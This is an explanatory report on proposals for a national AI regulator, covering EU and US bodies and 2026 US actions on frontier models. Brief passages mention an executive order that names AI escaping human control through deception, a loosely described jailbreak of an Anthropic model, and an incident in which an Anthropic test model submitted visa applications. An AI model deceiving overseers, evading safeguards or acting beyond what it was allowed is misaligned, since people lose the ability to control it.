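# Proposals for a national AI regulator and the foreign bodies they draw on

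## What a dedicated AI regulator does

A dedicated AI regulator is a public body that mainly supervises artificial intelligence and can make binding demands on the companies that build it. Few governments have one. The European Union has the European AI Office, a part of the European Commission (the EU's executive) that oversees the makers of the largest AI models. The United States has several proposals for a regulator but has not created one. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) points out that the country already has specialised bodies for nuclear power, the environment and consumer finance, and argues for one for AI.

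Most governments so far leave AI to existing authorities. A data protection authority regulates the personal data used in AI systems, a consumer agency acts against false claims about them, a medical regulator approves diagnostic software and a financial supervisor oversees automated lending. Computer Weekly reported in 2026 that Britain had at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI and none dedicated to it. In the United States, sector agencies apply powers that Congress gave them under older laws, and the states write many of the binding rules, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). EU member states must each name authorities to enforce the EU's AI law, and they mostly pick existing ones. The European think tank interface counted 19 states that had chosen or proposed theirs by early 2026. Most of these divided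 the work among sector regulators, as many as 14 in one country, and only Poland was creating a new institution.

This arrangement rests on the idea that law should regulate an activity regardless of the tool used to carry it out. *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues, 2021) makes this case from inside Malta's technology authority, which Ellul chaired. One of its examples is credit scoring. In 1974 the US Congress banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and the ban applies equally whether a clerk or an algorithm rejects the applicant.

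That works well enough for uses of AI, but less well for the properties of the underlying model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce it depends on the model's training data and its developer's safety tuning, and the imagery can then turn up wherever the model is used. A bank supervisor has no authority over that developer. In the twenty jurisdictions the paper mapped, four in five of the bodies that govern AI had mandates older than general-purpose AI.

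### Large models, training runs and FLOP

A large model is an AI model trained on broad data with very large amounts of computing, which enables it to do many kinds of task, such as writing text or computer code, or generating images. The corresponding term in EU law is "general-purpose AI model". The most capable models at a given time are usually called frontier models.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how during a training run developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, while an algorithm corrects the model's mistakes by adjusting the strength of its internal connections. The most computationally intensive stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model for particular purposes. Building a leading system from scratch now costs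 hundreds of millions of dollars.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or 21 followed by 24 zeros.

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute, measured in FLOP, above which legal duties begin. The EU's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The law presumes that a model above it is among the most capable, and its developer takes on extra duties. California's 2025 law on frontier models starts at 10^26. Lawmakers like such thresholds because training compute is a useful proxy for ability, as Epoch AI notes, and because developers can usually tell in advance that a training run will exceed one.

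A compute threshold is still a crude measure. In a count running to about mid-2025, Epoch AI found 33 models it believed were above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 it could not confidently place below that level. Developers often publish too little to calculate compute directly, so the researchers inferred many figures from test scores. When they checked this method, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Outsiders therefore can't reliably tell which models the law covers. A fixed threshold also covers more models as training runs grow, which is why the Commission must adjust the European one as the technology changes.

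Oversight of large models centres on a few companies because few can pay for the runs. The 33 models on that list came from twelve developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power that five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent: about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The estimates have wide ranges, and Google DeepMind could well have been ahead of OpenAI. All five developers are American. Most other governments that want a say over such models must deal with companies that they can neither license nor tax, as Schwab and colleagues observe.

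### The tasks

A legislature can give an AI regulator some or all of eight tasks.

- Making rules. American laws often state broad duties and leave the technical detail to an agency, according to the AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter*; an AI regulator might settle, for instance, what a safety test has to cover.
- Collecting information. A developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks at most once it knows that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.
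- Testing models. Britain's AI Security Institute examined Claude Mythos, a model that its developer Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release, and warned within a week that it could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.
- Licensing. Under a proposal that Brookings, another Washington research institution, published in 2026, every frontier model would need a government licence, and the government would grant it on the strength of independent audits.
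- Handling incident reports. Developers of the models with the heaviest EU duties must report serious incidents, and possible remedies, to the AI Office.
- Investigating. Sunstein would give his commission the authority to find facts for itself, so that it need not take a company's account of an accident on trust.
- Fining. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models that break the rules.
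- Coordinating other regulators. Tom Barrett, a Republican congressman, introduced a bill in October 2026 for a White House office that would align AI policy across federal agencies, as reported in MeriTalk's *Barrett Introduces Bill to Create Federal AI Oversight Office*.

These tasks depend on one another. An agency can't fine a company for a breach it never hears about, and a testing team learns only as much as its access to the model allows. Licensing is the most burdensome task because a company must wait for approval before selling its product, whereas in most markets the authority objects only after the product is on sale. Sunstein firmly supports giving an American commission the power to write rules and impose civil penalties, but on licensing he says only, "This is not clear."

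### Four kinds of body

Some of the eight tasks require no power over companies, so proposals for "an AI agency" can mean very different institutions. Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish the four main kinds.

An advisory commission studies a problem, publishes recommendations and normally closes down. The most cited example is the US National Security Commission on AI, which worked from 2018 to 2021. It could try to persuade Congress and the president, but it had no power to give orders to companies.

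A coordinating office lasts longer and works on the government itself. The office in Barrett's bill would advise the president, coordinate federal agencies and watch for new risks. SCSP's *Options for an AI Governance Entity*, a short paper from an American policy group, compares three places to put a new authority: a standalone agency, an office inside an existing department, and a unit in the White House. The White House unit would be neutral among the departments, but it could not regulate directly and would depend on them to act. In August 2026, Bill Gates proposed something close to this, though his proposal could easily be mistaken for a call for a regulator. He called for national bodies that can set AI priorities across government, on the grounds that single regulators may miss risks that span several sectors. *Gates's call for AI coordination tests UK's sector-led model* (Howse,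 2026) therefore compares his proposal with Britain's decision to raise AI strategy to the Cabinet Office.

Testing institutes, the best known of which is Britain's, evaluate models but cannot compel or punish anyone. Schwab and colleagues found that nearly every evaluation body in their sample lacked the power to act on its own findings.

A regulator with binding powers can issue legally enforceable demands and prohibitions and impose fines. The European AI Office is one example, although the European Commission, which it is part of, makes the formal decisions.

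*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sensibly lists a coordinating body, an authority with legal powers over AI and a specialist safety institute separately in its scoring criteria for countries, because a government can have one without the others. Real bodies do not always fit these categories. The Maltese authority that Ellul and colleagues describe offered technology audits that were voluntary in principle, but Malta's financial regulator then made them compulsory for cryptocurrency businesses, and the health authority insisted on one for the national COVID-19 tracing app. The technical authority handled the audits but relied on other regulators' powers to make them compulsory.

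### Three questions to ask of any such body

Titles and mission statements are a poor guide to what an institution can do. Three questions get further.

The European AI Office can demand information from AI developers, but Britain's institute cannot. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train the top models, and that it could work quickly on Claude Mythos because it had been lucky enough to get access. Outside testers are generally in the same position. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, two of whom were senior AI officials in the US government, describes access that a company grants at its own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. The European AI Office can require a developer to hand over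 documents on a model's design, training process, data and computing. These documents fall far short of showing everything, but the developer has no right to refuse to provide them.

A regulator that licenses models can stop one before release. A fine does not do this directly, because a rich company may prefer to pay it. Sunstein proposes emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats, which could also work after release. The United States has no dedicated AI regulator, but in June 2026 its Commerce Department used export controls, a tool for restricting sales abroad, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. It lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) presents the episode as an argument for a dedicated agency. By itself, the episode shows only that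 a government can halt a model without such an agency, though with no settled procedure for deciding when to do so or when to lift the restriction.

Courts can nearly always overrule a regulator, and Sunstein wants judicial review of his commission's rules and penalties. To keep political pressure out, he would prefer a commission of five members whom the president could not dismiss at will. But he thinks Congress probably lacks the constitutional power to create one, because the Supreme Court has recently all but abolished independent agencies, with the central bank as the clear exception. His fallback is a public promise by the president to remove members only for good cause, which nobody could enforce. *New Digital Regulator Summit 2026* (Lenhart and Ramzanali, 2026), a research agenda for a new American agency, leaves open whether a commission or a single director would hold up better,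 and how an agency's decisions might survive a change of president. It also raises concerns about capture, in which an industry comes to steer the agency that supervises it.

The EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the AI Act means, and the Commission acknowledges that its guidelines for model developers are not legally binding. A company that disagrees with the Commission's reading of the Act can take the dispute to the Court.

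## The US National Security Commission on AI, 2018 to 2021

Writers who call for a national AI regulator sometimes cite a "US National AI Security Committee" as a precedent. No American body seems to have had that exact name. The most likely candidate is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary panel that advised the US president and Congress until it closed on 1 October 2021. American journalists have also called it a committee, for example in *Mignon Clyburn Named to Artificial Intelligence Commission* (Multichannel News) and *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (The Batch, an AI newsletter). The name could also refer to the National AI Advisory Committee, a Homeland Security board of 2024, or a commission that members of Congress proposed in 2023, but none of these was a regulator either.

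### How Congress set it up

Congress created the commission in section 1051 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019, titled *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. President Trump signed the act on 13 August 2018. The section established an independent commission in the executive branch to review advances in AI, machine learning and related technologies. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *Defense Authorization Act Creates New Commission* (2018) that the first report was due within six months, but the full membership became public only in January 2019 and the initial report followed in July.

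Members of Congress chose most of the commissioners. This method of appointment appears in an earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018), by the senators Joni Ernst, a Republican, and Catherine Cortez Masto, a Democrat. Under that bill, the secretary of defence would choose two of the 15 members and the secretary of commerce one. The senior majority and minority members of the armed services, intelligence and commerce committees in each house would choose the other twelve, one each. The appointments that followed the final law fit this pattern. The chair of the House commerce committee, Frank Pallone, picked Mignon Clyburn, a former member of the Federal Communications Commission. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, first chose a sitting senator and then replaced him with Chris Darby, who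 ran an investment firm serving the intelligence agencies.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. Schmidt was still a technical adviser to Google's parent company when the membership became public. Inside Defense reported that executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle also had seats. All four companies stood to gain if the government bought more AI and computing. The arrangement was easier to defend because the commission only gave advice, and it brought in people who knew the industry from the inside. A country could hardly put the same people on a body that fined or licensed their employers.

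The commission's budget was modest. C4ISRNET's *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future* (2019) took its figures from the act, and its answer was "Probably not". The Ernst and Cortez Masto bill would have closed the commission on 1 October 2020, but the commission got one more year.

### What it could do

The commission's mandate was about American strength in AI. According to the preface to its *Final Report*, Congress told it to study competitiveness, how to keep a technological lead, research funding, the workforce, the risks of military use, ethics and data standards. The list did not include supervising companies. The closest provision in the Senate bill was an instruction to consider "appropriate mechanisms for managing such technology".

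The Senate bill also gave the commission no power to demand documents or testimony from companies, so it relied on invitations. By November 2019 officials and outside experts had given it more than 200 briefings, some of them classified. In September 2020 the commission published a notice asking small and medium-sized AI firms to describe their experience of working with the federal government, with the aim of improving how the government buys technology (NSCAI 2020). Replies were voluntary, whereas the European AI Office can require companies to answer its questions.

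The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, sued the commission in 2019 to see its records. A federal court ruled that December that the commission had to answer freedom-of-information requests, and in June 2020 that it had to hold open meetings. By the time of its final report, the commission had held five public sessions totalling about 15 hours and released more than 2,500 pages in response to freedom-of-information requests. It described this record as a commitment to transparency, though a court had ordered much of it.

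The commission had no power to issue licences or impose fines, so it could not have stopped a model or a training run. The courts never needed to review its recommendations because they were not binding.

The commission had direct access to lawmakers. Between its first and final reports, it sent Congress and the president two interim reports, two additional quarterly memoranda and a series of papers on the COVID-19 pandemic. It also drafted bills and executive orders, so that lawmakers who liked an idea had the wording ready. In the summer of 2020, Representative Elise Stefanik offered a package of its recommendations as an amendment to the next defence bill, according to a list of amendments from the House Armed Services Committee (2020). The lawmaker who opened a hearing with four of the commissioners described the commission as "a commission created by this committee", according to the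 House Armed Services Committee's record.

### What it recommended

All 15 members agreed to the final report, which came out in March 2021. Schmidt and Work wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They worried most about China, which they thought could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. They wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be ready to use AI by 2025.

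Several of the recommendations were for new institutions, and the most important was a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, a chapter of the report, argues that the council was needed because separate White House bodies handled security, economic policy and science, and nobody below the president and vice president could settle disputes among them. The vice president would chair the council, and a new presidential assistant would run it day to day.

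The advisory commission's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) includes a draft order to create the council, which would be a coordinating office in the terms of the opening section. The members would be the vice president, eight cabinet-level officials such as the attorney general and the budget director, the president's main policy advisers, the trade representative and the country's top military officer. They would write a national technology strategy every year, align the departments' policies and match budgets to the strategy. Federal agencies would have to give the council information on request. The draft places no such duty on companies, and it forbids the council to interfere with the departments' existing authority.

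The report also called for a Digital Service Academy to train technologists for government, much as the military academies train officers, and a civilian reserve of people with the same skills. A National Technology Foundation would fund the development of scientific results into working technology, which existing research funders tend to neglect. The government would triple the number of federally funded AI research institutes and give researchers outside the largest companies and richest universities access to computing power, data and test facilities.

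Schmidt and Work asked for about $35 billion to bring advanced chip-making back to the United States and $40 billion for AI research, which they called "a modest down payment". NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* proposed doubling the annual budget for non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026. The government had spent just under $1 billion on such research in fiscal 2020. Companies were to contribute $1 billion voluntarily to a non-profit consortium over five years.

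The commission's oversight proposals dealt with the government's own use of AI. NSCAI's *Upholding Democratic Values* covers intelligence agencies, border officers and the police, and recommends that agencies disclose more about the AI they use, keep testing it after they start using it, and give people a way to challenge decisions that it influenced. The commissioners declined to set all the limits themselves. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) observed that the government could extend these tools, which included risk assessments, audits and tests, to private companies, with large effects on the industry. That is a fair reading of where the ideas could lead, but the commission had not proposed it.

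### What became law

Before the commission published its final report, Congress wrote 19 of its recommendations into the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021, according to a former commission spokesperson quoted in The Batch. These recommendations included testing military recruits for computational thinking, training personnel departments to find AI talent, and funding AI research outside defence. According to the same account, the State Department set up a cyberspace bureau in January 2021, partly in response to the commission's concerns.

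Proposals that were expensive or called for new institutions did less well. By one estimate, Congress and successive presidents had carried out about a fifth of all the recommendations by December 2024. The council, the academy and the foundation had still not been created by then. Chips were an exception, as the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in incentives for factories, more than the commission had asked for. In May 2024, less than a year and a half before the target year for research funding, the Senate AI Working Group was still urging Congress to reach $32 billion "as soon as possible".

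This record is mixed, though good for a body that could only persuade. It suggests that a commission can get modest measures into a bill that is going to pass anyway, but has much less influence over anything that needs a new institution or a lot of new money, and a regulator needs both.

### Other bodies the name could refer to

The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) has the title most similar to the commission's. Congress provided for it in a 2020 law. Under the U.S. Code, the secretary of commerce appoints its members after considering suggestions from Congress, industry, non-profit organisations and scientists. The first 27 took their seats in 2022 (Nextgov, *27 Artificial Intelligence Experts First To Serve On Commerce Advisory Board*, 2022). Like the commission, it had industry members. NAIAC's *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) lists a Google executive as vice chair, and a co-founder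 of Anthropic, a trade unionist and academics among the members.

The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) advises the president and the White House office that coordinates AI policy. It has addressed safety more directly than the commission did. NAIAC's *Recommendations* (2023) proposed a rapid response team for AI, sponsored by several agencies and modelled on government responses to cyberattacks. NAIAC's web page, *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025), lists another proposal, "Require Public Summary Reporting on Use of High-Risk AI". The committee could recommend such a requirement but not impose it.

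The Department of Homeland Security established its AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024. Its 22 members, drawn from technology companies, infrastructure operators, public office, civil rights groups and universities, were to advise on the safe use of AI in pipelines, power grids, transport and internet services. Binance's *US Department of Homeland Security Establishes AI Security and Assurance Committee* (2024), an item that the cryptocurrency exchange took from the news outlet PANews, gives the board the wrong name, apparently through translation back into English. The name "US National AI Security Committee" may have arisen the same way, though this is unproven.

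The proposed National AI Commission came closest to the subject of regulation. Members of both parties introduced a bill for it in the House in June 2023. *International Comparison and Inspiration of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Policies and Measures* (Wang, Chen and Xiong, 2024), a survey from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes a companion Senate proposal for 20 members from government, industry, civil society and computer science, who would work out a strategy for regulating AI. The survey overstates the bill's role by treating it as preparation for a national regulator, because Congress would still have had to enact the commission's strategy. Congress did not pass the bill. The survey also counts a 2023 announcement by the US commerce secretary as a plan for an American AI regulator, but the department set up a testing institute.

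Two more recent bodies are weaker matches. The Testing Risks of AI for National Security Taskforce brings together more than ten federal agencies around that institute, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* requires the Pentagon committee to produce a report by the end of January 2027 and ends its authority at the end of that year.

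### What a country copying the commission would get

A government that copied the commission could expect a detailed strategy and accompanying draft laws for roughly $10 million and two years of work. If it also copied the appointment method, legislators would choose most of the people who wrote the proposals they later voted on. That is worth having, particularly where lawmakers know little about AI and the parties distrust each other.

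A country that copied the commission would not get any information that companies preferred to keep private, or anybody with the authority to act on a dangerous model. The experts would leave when the commission closed, so the government would have no permanent staff able to interpret a developer's safety tests. The country would also need to change the mandate. The American commissioners set out to help their country win a technological competition, whereas a country without frontier developers of its own needs to get answers from foreign companies. The 2023 House bill is the better model for the mandate, because it made regulation the subject of the commission it proposed.

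In the United States, the question of where to put an AI authority was taken up by SCSP, the commission's private successor, which Schmidt founded in October 2021. SCSP compared the options for a governing body in 2023, more than a year and a half after the commission had closed.

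## US oversight of large models without a national regulator

Without a national AI regulator, the federal government has overseen large models through statutes that Congress wrote for defence supplies and exports. Where no statute fitted, it has asked companies to cooperate. Several states have passed their own binding laws.

### The reporting duty of 2023

President Joe Biden signed the first federal measure aimed at large training runs, Executive Order 14110, on 30 October 2023. An executive order instructs federal agencies and can impose duties on companies only where Congress has already given the president that power. This one gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or had shown an intent to develop them. The U.S. Code reprints the order in its *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* chapter.

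The order defined such a model mainly by its capabilities. The model had to be trained on broad data, contain at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and be good at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards that blocked these uses.

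Nobody can test a model for such abilities before it exists, so the order also set compute thresholds that applied until the Commerce Department wrote its own. The main threshold was 10^26 operations, but it was 10^23 for models trained mostly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins. These models are usually far smaller than language models, and the drafters presumably worried that even a small one could help someone design a pathogen.

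A company above the threshold had to describe its current and planned training, say who owned and held the finished model's parameters, and explain how it protected the training and the parameters from theft or tampering. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. NIST, the federal standards agency, was to write guidance on these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

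The order also required anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre with fast internal connections. At full capacity, such a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. The government would therefore have learned where a reportable training run could happen as well as who was planning one. Under a separate sanctions law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, American cloud companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

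The main reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct and survey industry for national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses to answer a survey under the act risks a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The order used the act only to collect information and gave the Commerce Department no authority to forbid a training run or delay a release.

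In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a standing rule. Every quarter, companies would report to the bureau any training runs above 10^26 operations, and any large computing clusters, that they had under way or planned within the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. Without the six-month requirement, a run lasting a few weeks could start and finish between two reports.

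The bureau had not finalized the rule when President Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025. He revoked the order that day, which ended the testing and reporting requirements that Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* mentions. Since then, no federal rule has specifically required a developer to tell the government about a training run. Trump could end this duty alone because Congress had never written it into a statute.

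### The testing institute

One Biden-era institution, the US AI Safety Institute, survived the change. The Commerce Department founded it within NIST in November 2023. Like other testing institutes, it can't compel companies, so it works by agreement. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to get access to their major new models before and after public release and give the companies feedback on safety.

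The institute chairs an interagency taskforce formed in November 2024. According to NIST, its first members included the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories. The members run joint risk assessments and red-team exercises, and share specialists and equipment. The Energy Department's laboratories, for example, employ many nuclear weapons experts, whom a standards agency has little reason to hire.

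Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its new mandate put more weight on national security, foreign competitors' models and service to industry. Companies still shared their models with the government. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft were all giving it early access by mid-2026. Meta was the only holdout. Officials were reportedly urging it to submit its models but could not require it to.

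### Voluntary review and its limits

Anthropic's Mythos model, whose hacking abilities alarmed officials and business leaders, pushed the Trump administration towards reviewing models before release. Trump was due to sign an order on such reviews on 21 May 2026, but the White House postponed the ceremony over fears that the order would hurt American competitiveness. The version he signed on 2 June cut the government's review window from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

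The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models were "covered frontier models". A developer could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before passing the model to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to pick those partners.

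This order is much narrower than the 2023 one. It covers hacking but not biological weapons or loss of human control. A developer may ask whether a model still under development will be covered, but nobody has to report a training run or a computing cluster. The order also rules out a compulsory scheme, because nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

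Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on one company anyway.

### Export controls on two Anthropic models

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter signed by Lutnick that required a licence before any foreign national could use its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had some safeguards removed and went to a limited set of users. American export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the letter also covered foreign users in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

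The reason for the order is still in dispute. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also do. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions another possible motive, based on a single source, that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the government never raised this. Commerce did not publish the letter, so outsiders had no good way to judge between these accounts.

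The letter was binding, and a company that exports without a required licence can face criminal penalties. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the two powers the letter cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also let the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a particular company that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia.

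Mayer Brown's lawyers doubt that these powers extend that far. In opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had advised companies that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A customer who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but not the model. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have it. Rules aimed at military intelligence in named countries are also an odd basis for a ban on all foreigners. One Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

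The Commerce Department relaxed the controls in two steps. A second letter on 26 June let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, and the department dropped the remaining controls four days later. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Fable 5 was available worldwide again by 1 July. Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a program that screens requests to the main model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* puts the classifier's success rate at over 99% against the technique first revealed in a report by Amazon.

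According to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", using the language of a licensing authority. CAISI helped test the model, but another part of the department had the power to keep it off the market.

Anthropic complied but objected to the method. It supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute grants the power and the process is transparent and based on technical facts. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, but Hoefer, who had no model at stake, has a related worry that each letter of this kind becomes a precedent, and that the precedents can add up to a rule that never went through public comment. However, a rule with a comment period takes months, and officials could not have waited that long if they had been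 right about the danger.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On the day Commerce sent its second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI announced its next family of models, GPT-5.6, the strongest of which was called Sol. OpenAI did not put the models on general sale. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, it says that, at the government's request, it was starting with a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Constantin (2026), however, describes the roughly 20 partners as approved by Washington in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*. Approving individual customers would give the government much more control than only seeing a list of them.

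CAISI then evaluated the models, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Officials were interested in Sol's abilities in biology and coding as well as hacking (Quartz, 2026), so the review was broader than the June order. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government* reports that Commerce approved a public launch after CAISI ran additional tests. The models went on general sale on 9 July.

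Bloomberg reporters Eastland and Cook wrote that OpenAI "made significant changes at the government's request" before releasing Sol, but they did not say what the changes were. The staged launch was evidently one, and there may have been others to the model or its safeguards.

No published order or statute required OpenAI to wait, and the June order says participation is voluntary. But the same department had just put a rival's best models out of action with one letter, which made its request hard to refuse. This probably explains why OpenAI complied while publicly objecting that such a process should not become the "long-term default". Anthropic also called the government's actions excessive. By mid-July the White House was considering a plan for an independent body that would vet models with industry input and report to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

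### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration's next step was a voluntary agreement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed on 29 September 2026. Trump has ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

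Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out the four layers of control that the companies promised. They will monitor models during training and use, for example to stop them from hacking into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor will check it again. Both will report to a committee of independent board members. The accord suggests only that it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

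Trump called the commitments "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, but they are not legally binding. Consumer protection law may come closest to making them enforceable, because the Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that deceives customers by breaking a public promise. The accord may also expose its signatories to antitrust lawsuits, because it commits them to meeting regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust claims accusing AI companies of coordinating the pace of development.

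On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). In the terms of the opening section, the task force is a temporary coordinating office.

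The force has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and on what the federal government should do about them. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) dates the start of that period to 15 October, when the members adopted their charter, so the report would be due around 12 February 2027. At that meeting, the members also asked the president's science advisers for a study of cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", but did not discuss any new laws or rules. The charter lets Wiles extend the force or transfer its functions to another agency, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian report based on a copy of the charter that Politico obtained.

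In the week of that first meeting, the force dealt with its first incident, in which an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. The force's leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate fixes. Michael is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. No federal statute or rule requires these reports.

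Kupor seems to want more than this. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* describes an interview in which he raised the possibility that auditors would report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement. "We're not just going to sit around and wait," he said. He had in mind existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility, which mostly apply after someone has been harmed.

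The force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on deadlines for the promises in the accord. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for those controls in place. Each will also "aim" to hold a meeting of its independent board committee by then, as quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

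The companies have to hire auditors by the end of December, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing any work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company that missed every date would face embarrassment and an annoyed White House. That can matter to a company, as OpenAI's behaviour in June suggests, but how much it matters depends entirely on how much the administration of the day cares. The June export-control letters remain the only federal action of 2026 that legally compelled a developer to restrict a frontier model.

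### What the states require

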